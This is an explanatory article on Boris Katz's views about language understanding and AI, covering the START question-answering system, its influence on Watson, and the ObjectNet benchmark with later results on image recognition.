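# Boris Katz on language, intelligence and the limits of AI

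## Who is Boris Katz, and where has he stated his views on AI?

Boris Katz (born 1947) is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has worked since the 1960s on getting computers to use human language. He created START, a program that answers questions in ordinary English and went on the web in 1993. He later helped build ObjectNet, a set of photographs for testing whether computers can recognise household objects from odd angles and in odd places. In 2019, Katz argued that training systems on very large amounts of text or images, the method behind most recent progress in AI, would not by itself produce real understanding.

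### From Moscow to MIT

Katz described his beginnings to the journalist Will Knight in *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed...* (2019), and later to students in *A Conversation with Dr. Boris Katz* (2019). As an undergraduate at Moscow University in the 1960s, he used a BESM-4, a Soviet mainframe that accepted only octal code, which is written in the digits 0 to 7. To add two numbers, a programmer wrote one code for "plus" and more codes for the numbers. Katz disliked this and began to think about better ways for people to communicate with computers.

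Katz's first project was a program for fifth- or sixth-grade algebra word problems, such as those about cars and trains travelling between cities. The program had to read the problem as text, work out the question, and solve it. By his account, a successor eventually solved a whole textbook of such problems. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to turn the sentences into something a machine can calculate with, and much of Katz's later work on language is about that step.

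Then he wrote a program that composed poems in Russian. He wrote the code on paper, an operator in one office turned it into punch cards, and Katz carried the cards to another operator, who told him which day to come back. One extra or missing hole ruined the run, and he repaired the cards with glue. When the poems came off the printer, at about three in the morning, their beauty stunned him. They "appeared to be produced by an intelligent entity", he told Knight, and he decided on the spot to spend his life creating intelligent machines. Half a century after writing the program, he told Knight that people feel Siri and its rivals are intelligent, but that they are not even close.

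Katz took a candidate's degree, roughly a doctorate, in 1975, and left the Soviet Union in November 1978 after Senator Edward Kennedy intervened on his family's behalf. The first office he walked into was at what is now MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where he got a job and has worked ever since. According to his staff profile, MIT CSAIL's *Boris Katz*, he is a principal research scientist and head of the InfoLab Group, with more than 80 publications and two US patents. IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used ideas from START, which was also the basis of a telephone assistant that his group built for Nokia before the iPhone existed.

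Katz moved beyond language around 2011. He and several colleagues wrote a proposal to the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of basic research, called Brains, Minds, and Machines. They argued that no single discipline could solve the problem of intelligence, whether computer science, cognitive science or neuroscience. They also wanted research to combine language, vision and robotics. Katz thinks AI researchers made a big mistake in letting these become separate fields whose members hardly knew one another's work. The foundation paid for a joint MIT-Harvard centre, where, according to MIT CSAIL, Katz co-leads the work on visual intelligence. The money let him hire people from other fields, and his group began studying vision, robotics, and how children learn language and come to understand what other people are thinking.

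He told the students openly that he was new to vision. That deserves some weight in judging his claims about image recognition, although his group had spent several years on ObjectNet by the time he made them.

### The interview, the talk and the lecture

Katz's views on AI are on record in three places, and they differ a good deal in kind.

The earliest is Katz's 2015 lecture on vision and language. He gave it to a summer course, and MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free library of teaching material, has published it. Most of it is a technical account of how START works, with shorter parts on recognising scenes, the Nokia phone and Watson. It also contains an early version of his scepticism. Reports that machines outperform people at some visual task did not impress him, because machines have always outperformed people at something. A five-dollar calculator, for example, multiplies better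 than anyone in the room. By the same reasoning, a program that beats people at telling twenty breeds of dog apart has not solved vision. Katz added that he did not have a dramatically better solution himself. This admission matters because he had spent decades on a different kind of system, built on grammar and explicit knowledge, and a listener could easily mistake his doubts about machine learning for promotion of his own work.

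Knight's interview appeared in *MIT Technology Review* on 13 March 2019. It has nine questions with short written-up answers, and is the most quotable and least detailed of the three. Knight asked about personal assistants, machine learning, common sense, and what researchers should do instead. The word "doomed" appears in the headline but not in Katz's answers. Katz told Knight that the assistants are "so incredibly stupid" and that current techniques, though great, will not solve the problem of real understanding. His criticism is harsh, but it is about understanding, and an assistant could keep improving and selling for years without understanding anything.

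The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recorded the third source, the conversation with visiting summer students, on 10 July 2019 and posted it five days later. Katz begins with his career, from Moscow to the Nokia phone and the research centre, and then gives a slide talk on ObjectNet. The students asked questions during and after the slides, and some pushed back. One argued that the ability to generalise comes from having seen a great deal, and that 40,000 photographs amount to perhaps three days of a human life. Another asked whether training on an ObjectNet of 20 million images would close the gap. A third, who worked in a computer vision laboratory, pointed out that bigger networks keep doing better. In response, Katz was more qualified than he had been in print. He granted that his own results showed real progress, more than he had expected, and thought some existing ideas would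 probably survive alongside new ones. The transcript has many gaps where the words were unclear, so the exact phrasing is sometimes lost.

All of this predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The most advanced language model Katz comments on is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. These three sources and his MIT profile contain no later statement by him about large language models, though he may have made one elsewhere. On this record, his claims about the limits of such systems have to be judged as forecasts about models he had not seen.

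No interview with Katz on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* has turned up, although Fridman has worked at MIT and has interviewed both Tomaso Poggio, about brains, minds and machines, and David Ferrucci, about Watson. Katz is not a guest in #1 to #99 or #101 to #353, according to Karpathy's transcript collection *Lexicap*, the 2022 episode guide *Lex Fridman* and the podcast's own site. Nor is he in #361 to #406, which Episode Calendar and Play Podcasts' *Lex Fridman Podcast* list between them, or in #485 to #500, most of which appear in Podfriend's *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Episodes #100, #354 to #360, #407 to #484 and the few since August 2026 remain unchecked.

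### Machine learning, deep learning, language models and benchmarks

Katz directs his criticism at machine learning. Programmers who wanted a computer to find people in pictures used to write rules, such as that a human has a head and two hands. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies labeled examples, say a million photographs of spoons and a million of cats, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. It then uses those numbers to pick the most likely label for a new photograph. Nobody tells it what a spoon is for or that a spoon has a handle. Katz told the students that this approach had succeeded so well that it was very hard to argue with.

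Deep learning is machine learning with a neural network of many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values (the network's "parameters" or "weights"), adds up the products, applies a simple further operation and passes a new list to the next layer. If the input is a photograph of a chair, the first list records the colour and brightness of each dot in the picture. Early layers typically come to respond to edges, later ones to larger shapes such as legs and a back, and the last layer produces a score for every category the network can recognise. A well-trained network gives "chair" the highest score. Training shifts all the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. ResNet-152, one of the networks that Katz's group tested, has 152 layers and about 60 million weights. Katz noted that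 the networks then winning image competitions passed information only from small details up to whole objects, whereas the brain also has many connections running the other way.

A language model is a system that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In symbols, it estimates

P(next word | all the words so far),

the probability of each possible next word given everything before it. After "put the spoon on the", a good model gives "table" a high probability and "moon" a very low one. To write, the system picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again. The model that Knight asked about had learned to do this from 8 million web pages, and Katz conceded that so much training ensured "local coherence", in grammar and even in meaning. His own example was humbler. When he texts his children he hardly needs to type, because the phone guesses what he is about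 to say. He put this down to how predictable people are, and called it "just counting words and numbers".

That description fits the simplest predictive text, which can work from a table of how often one word follows another. It fits a neural language model less well, because such a model adjusts weights, as an image network does, rather than keeping a table of counts. The model can give sensible probabilities for a sentence that nobody has written before. ChatGPT and its successors are also trained further, after the prediction stage, to follow instructions and give useful answers.

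A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, which lets researchers compare systems by a single score. In 2019 the best score claimed for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, was about 97%, meaning that a program named the object correctly in 97 of every 100 photographs. An earlier paper had put human performance at 94%. Katz believed neither number meant much. He told the students that a person who failed to recognise 6% of the objects on the street would be in some danger, and that people who tried to use the 97% systems found they never worked out of the box. He also thought the score was harming research. Fewer and fewer people were working on object recognition, since no student wants to spend a doctorate on getting from 97% to 97.5%.

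### What he has said about AI risk

Katz was not asked about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could lead to human extinction or put the future permanently out of human control, and he does not mention it in any of the three sources. Knight came closest when he asked about the OpenAI model. Knight called it "dangerous", in quotation marks, because the company had held back the full version for fear of misuse. Katz replied that the examples were very impressive but that he was not sure what they teach us, and he did not address the danger.

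The hazards he does mention are failures of perception. A household robot will get stuck if it recognizes objects only in their usual positions, and a self-driving car must not mistake an upside-down object on the road for something else. In the 2015 lecture, Katz said the biggest problem with the learning systems of the day was that they sometimes give good results and "you have no idea why". He wanted systems that could explain their conclusions in ordinary language. People who work on AI safety have the same complaint, but Katz made it as a scientist who wants to know how a thing works, and he did not mention catastrophe.

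None of this establishes his position on existential risk. Someone who believes that machines understand nothing may think them harmless for that reason, or may worry more about letting them drive a car. Katz clearly wants intelligent machines to exist and has worked towards them since that night with the poems. In the interview, the talk and the lecture, he does not discuss how soon they might arrive or what governments should do about them.

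## How does START answer questions, and what does it understand?

START is close to the opposite of the learning systems that Katz criticises. People wrote its grammar, dictionary and rules by hand, and most of its answers come from material that people selected and labelled. The name is short for "SynTactic Analysis using Reversible Transformations". According to MIT InfoLab Group's *How START works*, one half of the program turns English into stored structures, the other turns those structures back into English, and both use the same grammar.

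### From a question to an answer

Katz and Levin (1988), in *Exploiting Lexical Regularities in Designing Natural Language Systems*, follow one small exchange from beginning to end. Someone types in the sentence "Mary presented Paul with a gift." START parses it, which means working out the subject, the verb and how the other words hang on them. Linguists draw the result as a tree. Katz finds such trees beautiful but, as Katz told his 2015 audience, horrible to store, match or search. START therefore boils the tree down to ternary expressions, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. The sentence about Mary becomes:

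`<<Mary present Paul> with gift>`

The inner expression records that Mary presented Paul. That expression is the subject of a larger one, whose relation is "with" and object is "gift". Because any expression can be nested inside another, the notation can represent very complicated sentences. START stores tense, negation and adverbs in a separate record attached to the expression.

Now someone asks, "Whom did Mary present with a gift?" English moves the question word to the front, so START moves it back, giving "Mary presented whom with a gift". It then treats this as an ordinary statement and converts it:

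`<<Mary present whom> with gift>`

Here "whom" works as a blank. START compares the pattern with everything it has stored, finds that the rest of the pattern matches the first expression, and fills the blank with "Paul". The generating half of the program turns the completed expression back into English and prints "Mary presented Paul with a gift." START handles a yes-or-no question the same way, but without a blank.

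### Different wording, same meaning

So far START has only handed back what somebody told it. It would also fail on the slightly different question "To whom did Mary present a gift?", because the new pattern is `<<Mary present gift> to whom>` and nothing in the store has that shape. Any speaker of English can see that the two wordings describe one event, and START needs a rule to connect them. Katz and Levin's term is an S-rule, where S stands for both syntax and semantics:

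If `<<A present B> with C>`, then `<<A present C> to B>`

START usually applies such rules backwards, and only when a question has no direct match. The new question fits the second half of the rule, with Mary as A, the gift as C and "whom" as B. The rule turns it into `<<Mary present whom> with gift>`, which START can already answer.

Writing a rule for every verb in English would take far too long. Levin, a linguist, had been studying a regularity that makes it unnecessary: verbs with similar meanings tend to allow the same rewordings. "Paul surprised the audience with his answer" can become "Paul's answer surprised the audience", and the same change works for "anger", "embarrass", "please" and more than a hundred other verbs of emotional reaction. One rule covers them all:

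If `<<A verb B> with C>`, then `<C verb B>`, provided that the verb belongs to the emotional-reaction class

The proviso prevents START from inferring that a gift presented Paul. It also makes the system easier to extend. Once someone enters "annoy" and its class, every rule for that class applies to the word.

START can also chain rules. Given the sentence "Jan loaded the truck with hay", it can answer the question "Was there hay on the truck?", although no stored expression gives the hay's location. START works backward from the question. Under one rule, hay is on the truck if somebody loaded hay onto it. Under a second, somebody loaded hay onto the truck if they loaded the truck with hay, which matches the sentence about Jan. Katz and Levin regard the second rule as knowledge of English and the first as knowledge of the world. START therefore has a little knowledge of the world, but only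 what people have written into it.

START can also distinguish between questions that look alike. After reading that Ann dressed and that Mary dressed the baby, it names Ann as the one who dressed herself. It answers "I don't know" to "Did Mary dress?", which is right because the question means "Did Mary put on her own clothes?" "Did Sally eat?" has the same form, but the answer is yes if Sally ate a pear. START gets both right because "dress" and "eat" belong to different verb classes.

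### Labels for things START cannot read

All this works on single sentences. A program that could read whole texts would also have to follow references from one sentence to the next, summarise, and draw common-sense conclusions. Katz saw no hope of such a program any time soon in *Natural Language Annotations* (1997), and he repeated the judgment in nearly the same words ten years later in *From Sentence Processing to Multimedia Information Access* (2007).

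Katz got around the problem with natural language annotations, which are English sentences or phrases that describe a piece of information. A person writes the annotation, and START parses it and stores it with a pointer to the information. In his example, the annotation "John Adams discovered Neptune using mathematics" points to two paragraphs on the planet's discovery. If a user asks who discovered Neptune, START builds `<who discover Neptune>`, matches it to the annotation, follows the pointer and displays the paragraphs.

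START never analyses the paragraphs themselves. Only the label has to be in English, so it can also point to a photograph, a map or a recording. It can even point to a procedure, which START runs to work out the distance between two places, the time in a foreign city or the value of a sum in another currency.

The Neptune example also shows how an annotation can oversimplify its text. In the paragraphs, Adams and Urbain Leverrier each calculate where an unseen planet should be, and two astronomers in Berlin then look there and see it. Whoever wrote the annotation named Adams as the discoverer. START cannot detect that the text is more complicated, though a person who reads the answer will notice. Katz accepted this limit. In *Annotating the World Wide Web* (Katz, 1997), he compared the system he wanted to a reference librarian, who has to know which book is relevant but doesn't have to understand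 everything in it.

Nobody could label every fact on the web one by one, so an annotation may contain slots. A single annotation of the form "[number] people live in [city]" can cover a whole table of populations.

Factual tables of this kind are the business of Omnibase, a companion program that treats many websites as if they were one database. Each thing in it is an object, each object has properties, and each property has a value. Katz, Lin and Felshin (2002), in *The START Multimedia Information System*, explain it with the question "Who directed Gone with the Wind?" The first obstacle is the title. To a parser that does not recognise it, the sentence makes as little sense as "Who hopped flown down the street?" Omnibase supplies the name and the fact that it belongs to a film, so START can read the question as "Who directed X?" and match it to an annotation with a slot for films. The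 result is a request:

`(get "imdb-movie" "Gone with the Wind (1939)" "DIRECTOR")`

Omnibase then runs a short script, handwritten for the Internet Movie Database, that fetches the film's page and uses a landmark in its text to locate the director. *Organizing and Accessing a Comprehensive Knowledge Base Using the World Wide Web* (Katz and Lin, 2003) shows that the request returns George Cukor, Victor Fleming and Sam Wood.

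Many questions are lookups of this sort. To answer "How big is Costa Rica?", START looks up the value of the property "area". A question about getting from Boston to New York concerns two objects rather than one, so START needs other annotations for it. If one question sits inside another, as in "When was the president of France born?", START uses the grammar to separate them, finds the president's name and then looks up the date of birth.

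### Results, and the work behind them

Between January 2000 and December 2002, people asked START about a million questions. Katz and Lin report that the system answered 67% of them successfully and that Omnibase handled 59% of those, or roughly two-fifths of all the questions. Even by the group's own count, START failed on about a third of the questions, although visitors to the site probably had some idea of what it covered.

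They also used questions from TREC, a series of public contests in text retrieval that the US standards agency NIST organises. Ten web sources arranged in Omnibase's format covered 37% of the questions from TREC-9 and 47% of those from TREC-2001. These figures are not scores from a competing entry, and a system with the right source can still give a wrong answer. So few sources covered so many questions because people repeatedly ask the same kinds of question, changing only the film or the country.

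The clearest evidence that grammar helps came from a test on an encyclopedia. A keyword search for "What do frogs eat?" returned 32 sentences, but only one answered the question, and the rest were about animals that eat frogs. Sapere, a prototype that extracted simplified ternary expressions automatically, returned only the right sentence. The researchers had picked questions in which word order matters, so the test does not measure how well Sapere would do on ordinary questions.

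The main difficulty was labour. Katz and colleagues admitted in 2002 that there was "simply too much content" for one research group, that only trained people could add to the system, and that a redesigned website could break the script written for it. Katz had proposed in 1997 that thousands of web users should write annotations, since annotations are in a language everybody knows. In *A Natural Language Interface for Mobile Devices* (2018), Katz, Borchardt and colleagues still described START as largely rule-based and thought full coverage would be difficult without some automation.

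By then they had begun to use machine learning. The question "Where did Einstein study?" shares no words with "alma mater", the label in Wikipedia's table of facts about him, and nobody can list every such mismatch. The group collected more than 15,000 questions from the public and trained a model to choose the right entry. In the chapter, they also call for more work on combining hand-written rules, for precision, with large-scale machine learning, for coverage. So although Katz criticized learning systems, he never proposed doing without them.

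### The Nokia phone and Watson

Katz's group built StartMobile, a phone assistant, for Nokia. Katz and colleagues reproduce screens from 2006 and 2007 that show it searching a calendar, giving directions and taking a picture. In a video Katz showed in his lecture, a user types a request to remind his mother to take her medicine at three, and the reminder appears on her phone.

Some requests depended on information stored only on the phone. "Is Carl at IBM?" might mean that Carl works there or that he is in the building. START passed the question to the phone without resolving the ambiguity. The phone's contacts listed Carl's employer, so it interpreted the question as being about employment and told the user that it had. Mistakes mattered more on a phone than on a website, because a message or reminder sent to someone else's phone is hard to take back.

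Katz is the only source for how the project ended. Nokia's managers liked the demonstration but wanted START to run on the phone itself, and it was too large. When Katz warned a senior vice-president about the new iPhone, the man laughed and said Nokia shipped a million phones a day.

The evidence for START's influence on Watson is better, though it does not cover everything Katz claims. In the lecture he listed four borrowings: ternary expressions, annotations, the object-property-value model, and the splitting of complex questions. Computerworld's *What makes IBM Watson smart* reports that IBM publicly credited MIT with the last two before the 2011 match. IBM did not mention the others. Hardesty (2011), in *The Brains Behind Watson*, adds ternary expressions, but he was writing for MIT's own news magazine and quotes only Katz.

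IBM's technical papers suggest that the company did a good deal of separate work on Watson. *Deep parsing in Watson*, by McCord, Murdock and Boguraev, describes Watson's parser, ESG, and a second program that simplified ESG's output so that "John sold a fish" and "A fish was sold by John" came out the same. START does something similar, but this doesn't establish that IBM borrowed the method. *Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA*, by Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues, describes splitting nested questions, as START does, and also questions that contain several independent facts, each of which can support or weaken a candidate answer.

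Katz said that Watson relied on START's methods when it could parse a question and had a suitable structured source, and on statistical learning for much of the rest. He told Hardesty that the most important part was Watson's ability to weigh thousands of candidate answers against one another.

That weighing could also go wrong. In the category "U.S. Cities", one clue asked for a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and another named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. According to Katz, Watson had learned from past games to give the category little weight, and had found that Toronto has a team in an American baseball league and an airport named after a World War I hero. A database lookup restricted to American cities could not have returned Toronto, though it might have returned no answer at all.

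There is much less evidence that START influenced Google and Siri. Katz said in the lecture that START's ideas had inspired both, along with Ask Jeeves and Wolfram Alpha. Katz and colleagues are more cautious in the 2018 chapter, where they say that Google's structuring of knowledge is "similar in spirit" to Omnibase and that commercial assistants use the same sort of technology as START. For Siri, Katz pointed mainly to the timing, since his group presented its phone work in September 2007 and the company started that December. Neither the similarity nor the timing shows that anyone at Google or Siri took the ideas from him.

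### The same question put to a language model

A current language model can also name the director of *Gone with the Wind*, without needing an entry for the film. The film's title and Victor Fleming's name appeared together in many of its training texts, so its weights make "Victor" and then "Fleming" likely next words. The same weights let it handle the sentence about Mary's gift in either wording, or in French, without a rule for the verb "present". Many assistants built on such models can also search the web and draw an answer from the pages they find, whereas START returned the paragraphs about Neptune for the user to read.

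Language models can answer a far wider range of questions than START, and more annotations would not have closed the gap. START's advantage is in how it fails. If no annotation matches a question, START has nothing to show and can say so. A language model always has some most probable next word, so it may name the wrong director as fluently as the right one, though training and web search make this less common. When START is wrong, a programmer can find the annotation, rule or script responsible and correct it. A language model's answer depends on millions or billions of weights, so a programmer has no comparable list of parts to check.

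Whether either system understands the question depends on what one means by understanding. START reliably identifies who did what to whom, which a keyword search does not, and Katz could reasonably call that a kind of understanding. But it has very little information about the things the words refer to. If someone replaced "gift" with an invented noun and added that noun to its dictionary, START would answer the questions about Mary just as well. It could not answer that Paul might thank her, or that the gift might be wrapped, unless someone had supplied those facts. A language model can give both answers and can usually explain what a gift is for.

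If understanding means drawing the ordinary consequences of a sentence, then the language model has more of it than START, even though nobody wrote a grammar for it. Katz would not accept fluent prediction as proof of understanding. But he did not think people had to write all of START's knowledge by hand. In the 2015 lecture, he said that a program might work out the verb classes from a large body of text, and that children presumably learn them in much the same way.

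## What did ObjectNet show about image recognition?

Katz's main evidence about learning systems comes from pictures rather than sentences. In the July 2019 talk, he asked the students why programs credited with about 97% accuracy on ImageNet worked so badly when people tried to use them. Part of the reason is that the 97% was scored generously. Katz's own slide showed the best network naming about 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly on its first guess, so the 97% must count a photograph as correct if any of five guesses is right. Katz thought the photographs themselves explained more of the gap.

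### The pictures people choose to share

ImageNet's makers sampled images at random from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr, but people upload the pictures they like, so the sample was not representative of the world. Katz called this the "best photos effect". In these pictures, planes are in the sky or on a runway, and frying pans are in kitchens. Objects are the right way up, unobstructed and photographed from a flattering angle. A network trained on such pictures can score well by learning what usually surrounds a frying pan, but this doesn't help it recognize a pan on a bed. Researchers use the term dataset bias when regularities in how the data were collected let a model score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

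People also rely on expectations, as Katz showed with a short video blurred until only rough shapes remained. The students easily described it as a man in an office picking up a phone and moving a mouse. Katz then played the sharp version, where the phone was a shoe, the mouse was a stapler, the headphones were Coke cans, the computer was a trash can and the disk drive was a toaster. The students immediately recognized each object.

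One of them objected that human experience is biased too, since nobody sees objects from every angle or at the bottom of the ocean. Katz agreed, and said this was why he had shown the video: people guess from habit, but drop the guess when the evidence contradicts it. The video tested only people, so with ObjectNet the group tried to find out whether machines could do the same.

### How the group collected its photographs

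In *ObjectNet*, which Katz co-wrote, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to take new photographs, following instructions that a computer had generated at random. The researchers started with 420 common household objects and removed 55 that people could not easily move, handle safely, agree on, or photograph without a risk to privacy. They removed another 52, such as golf clubs, because they were too rare, which left 313 classes.

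The photographers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The group paid them about ten dollars an hour, and each picture took about a minute and a half. It went like this:

1. The worker saw ten objects and picked one that was in the house, or asked for ten more. The software offered the less photographed objects more often, to keep the numbers even.
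2. The software chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations, and one of three camera positions: from above, from the side, or at 45 degrees.
3. The phone showed a rectangular box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from the usual position into the required one.
4. The worker posed the object, lined it up with the box on the camera screen and took the picture.
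5. The worker confirmed that the picture was sharp and showed the right thing, and other people checked it later.

For nearly every class, the app described the object in a few words and showed no example, because workers who saw a picture of a particular bottle would all have looked for one like it. Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

When Katz spoke to the students, the group was still collecting photographs. He reported about 70,000 so far, covering 324 classes and taken by some 4,000 people. The group had rejected 43% and kept about 40,000, and the same figure appears in the review summary from NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper. The most common fault, at 23%, was that workers who didn't have an object, such as a banana or an orange, had found a picture of one on Google and photographed the screen. Katz called about 10% of the photographs silly, such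 as one of a phone on a desk beside a cheque with its number showing. Another 10% came from businesses, in India he believed, that had put many workers in one office, so the same objects appeared repeatedly against the same background.

The published dataset is larger. Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. The share from centralised offices had grown to 20%. They removed pictures of screens because models classified them very easily, which makes sense, since these were again photographs from the web.

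ObjectNet also has an unusual rule that nobody may use its images to adjust a model's weights, and it has no matching training set. Most datasets split one collection into training and test parts, so a model can learn quirks that the two parts share. Each ObjectNet image has a red border one pixel wide, so that people can recognize it if it turns up in a training set. Testers remove the border before using the image.

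### How far the scores fell

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet.

ResNet-152 was tested on classes that appear in both ObjectNet and ImageNet, such as chairs, teapots and T-shirts. With one guess per picture, it correctly identified 29% of the ObjectNet photographs, which were taken to the group's instructions. Its score on ImageNet's photographs, which came from the web, was at least 40 points higher, or roughly 70%.

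The mistakes were not random. Katz showed the students a chair in an unusual position. ResNet-152's guesses, in order, were a vacuum cleaner, a cello, a banister, a shopping basket and a microphone. After looking at several such lists, he became a little more optimistic because he could see a reason for each guess, such as a curve that might belong to a cello. The network labelled an iron on a bathroom sink as a soap dispenser, apparently because of the sink. Its accuracy also varied widely by class, from between 60% and 80% on plungers, safety pins and drills to under 5% on plates and pitchers.

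To find out what caused the drop, the researchers ranked the rooms, rotations and camera positions from best to worst for each class, then averaged across classes. The gap in accuracy between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera positions and 20 for rotations. When they kept only the favourable conditions, most of the lost accuracy came back.

The gap between rooms is weaker evidence than it looks. There are only about 40 photographs of each object in each room, so a network that was equally good in every room would still do better in some by luck. Ranking the rooms after seeing the scores would then produce a gap, probably of ten points or more. The datasets also differ in other ways. According to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models*, many of ObjectNet's pictures came from outside the United States, and some show ripe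 oranges that are green. Accuracy clearly fell, but the ObjectNet paper does not show how much of the fall came from angles and rooms.

In a second experiment, the researchers made an exception to the no-training rule. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures and tested it on others. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, and to 50% with 64 per class, which was half the dataset. ObjectNet is harder to adapt to than eleven other datasets, where 8 pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. Because the earlier layers stayed fixed, the test shows that features learned from ImageNet were inadequate, but not what a network could learn from scratch with enough varied pictures.

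### Borji's objection

Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the comparison had mixed up two tasks. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one object close up, while an ObjectNet photograph shows a room, often with several objects, only one of which counts as the right answer. A network that names the table under the teapot is marked wrong, even though it has recognised an object in the photograph.

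Borji drew a box around the target in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the networks only the part inside the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original paper. Compared with his own results on whole pictures, the gain was 20 to 30 points, but those results were lower than the paper's, perhaps because his code lacked some of the usual processing. Accuracy on bananas rose from about 27% to 70%.

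In the direct comparison with the published figures, the boxes removed between a quarter and a third of the drop. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) also assumed, more generously, that the original code would have gained 30 points, and still found a gap of at least 15 points between the two datasets. He concluded that ObjectNet remained a hard and useful test.

Barbu and colleagues had described their pictures as easy in this respect, with the object near the centre and seldom hidden. The banana result suggests that the pictures were harder than that. Still, a box is a considerable hint, because someone who already knew the answer drew it. A robot looking for a banana has to find it without that help.

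Borji also found wrong labels, objects half covered by the hand holding them, and things he could hardly make out himself, including a tennis racket and a shovel. He questioned the original paper's human score of around 95%, because it came from seven people who were asked which objects were present in a scene, a different task from naming one isolated object.

### Scores since 2019

Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between the datasets was closing. It began to close soon afterwards, with models that learned from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021. It has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for a photograph and its caption closer together and pushes the lists for mismatched pairs apart. To classify a new photograph, a tester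 writes a sentence for each class and picks the class whose sentence has the list closest to the photograph's. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which still uses ObjectNet to test robustness, makes these sentences by adding the class name to "This is a photo of a".

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, compared their own model, built at Meta, with earlier ones that had also learned from paired images and text. None had been trained specifically for either test:

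| Model | Year | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | 2021 | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| CoCa | 2022 | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 87.6% | 85.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | 88.2% | 85.4% |

By 2023, with only one guess per picture, these models were slightly more accurate on ObjectNet's photographs, which were designed to defeat image recognition, than on ImageNet's.

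The rise from 29% to 88% somewhat overstates the improvement. ResNet-152 was choosing among all the categories in ImageNet, so it could answer "cello" even though ObjectNet has no cellos. The later models apparently choose among only the 113 shared names. When Bolya and colleagues used all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder scored 79.0%. That is still far above what any of the 2019 networks scored on an easier set of classes, and the gain is too large to be explained by the number of possible answers.

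Much of the improvement comes from scale. Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion pairs of images and text. SigLIP 2 scores 73.6% in a version with 0.1 billion weights and 88.0% in one with 1.1 billion, though the larger version also takes higher-resolution images. But Bolya and colleagues also gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet without adding data, by randomly cropping, flipping and changing the brightness of the training images.

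### How long people need to recognise a picture

Meanwhile, Katz's group had gone back to studying how people recognize images. The work draws on an everyday experience described in *Image recognition accuracy* (Gordon, 2023), in which a fuzzy thing on a couch might be a pillow or a coat, and after a couple of seconds turns out to be a friend's cat. The researchers measured how hard a picture is by how long a person needs to recognize what it shows.

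Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, selected pictures of 50 kinds of object from ImageNet and ObjectNet and cropped them around the object. Viewers saw a picture for between 17 and 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern to interrupt further processing. They then picked one of 50 names for the object. Each picture's minimum viewing time was the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers identified the object correctly. The final data covered 4,771 pictures and 200,382 judgments.

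The two datasets were about equally hard for people. This partly answers Borji's complaint about the human score, because the viewers were naming isolated objects. It also supports Katz's reading of the original result, that the 2019 networks did not perform poorly simply because the photographs were hard to see.

The other finding was that nearly 90% of the score on either ImageNet or ObjectNet came from pictures that people find easy. ObjectNet had almost as few hard pictures as ImageNet, even though its makers had spent years varying how objects were rotated and which rooms they were in.

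Most models did much worse on the hard pictures. People in the laboratory almost always identified these correctly when they had ten seconds. Larger versions of most models improved on the easy pictures but hardly at all on the hard ones, as measured by the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet. CLIP was the exception, for reasons the researchers could not explain, though even its largest versions seemed to be losing some of the advantage.

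People also failed on the hard pictures when they saw them only briefly, so their advantage over AI depends on having time to look. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed people each picture for 40 milliseconds, 150 milliseconds, or as long as they liked. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average and found the task very easy.

### Which of Katz's statements about networks still hold

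Katz's warning about the 97% has held up best. A high score on ImageNet did not mean that a network could recognise objects in an unfamiliar kitchen. The viewing-time results are another reason to distrust an average score when most of the pictures are easy.

Katz's general claim that networks do not generalise to new positions is no longer right for household objects. He showed the students an upside-down shoe on a kitchen counter and said that none of the networks could recognise it. That may well have been true of the ones he had tested, but a model that gets 88% on ObjectNet recognises most household objects in odd positions.

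He told MIT News that feeding in more data brought "diminishing returns", because nobody can view an object from every angle and in every setting. The reason he gave is still true, but it turned out to matter less than he expected. Models trained on billions of captioned pictures can handle many combinations of object, angle and room that were probably not in their training data. Katz had also said that the field needed new ideas, and learning from captions was one. But it worked in combination with far more data, so the later scores only partly support his view.

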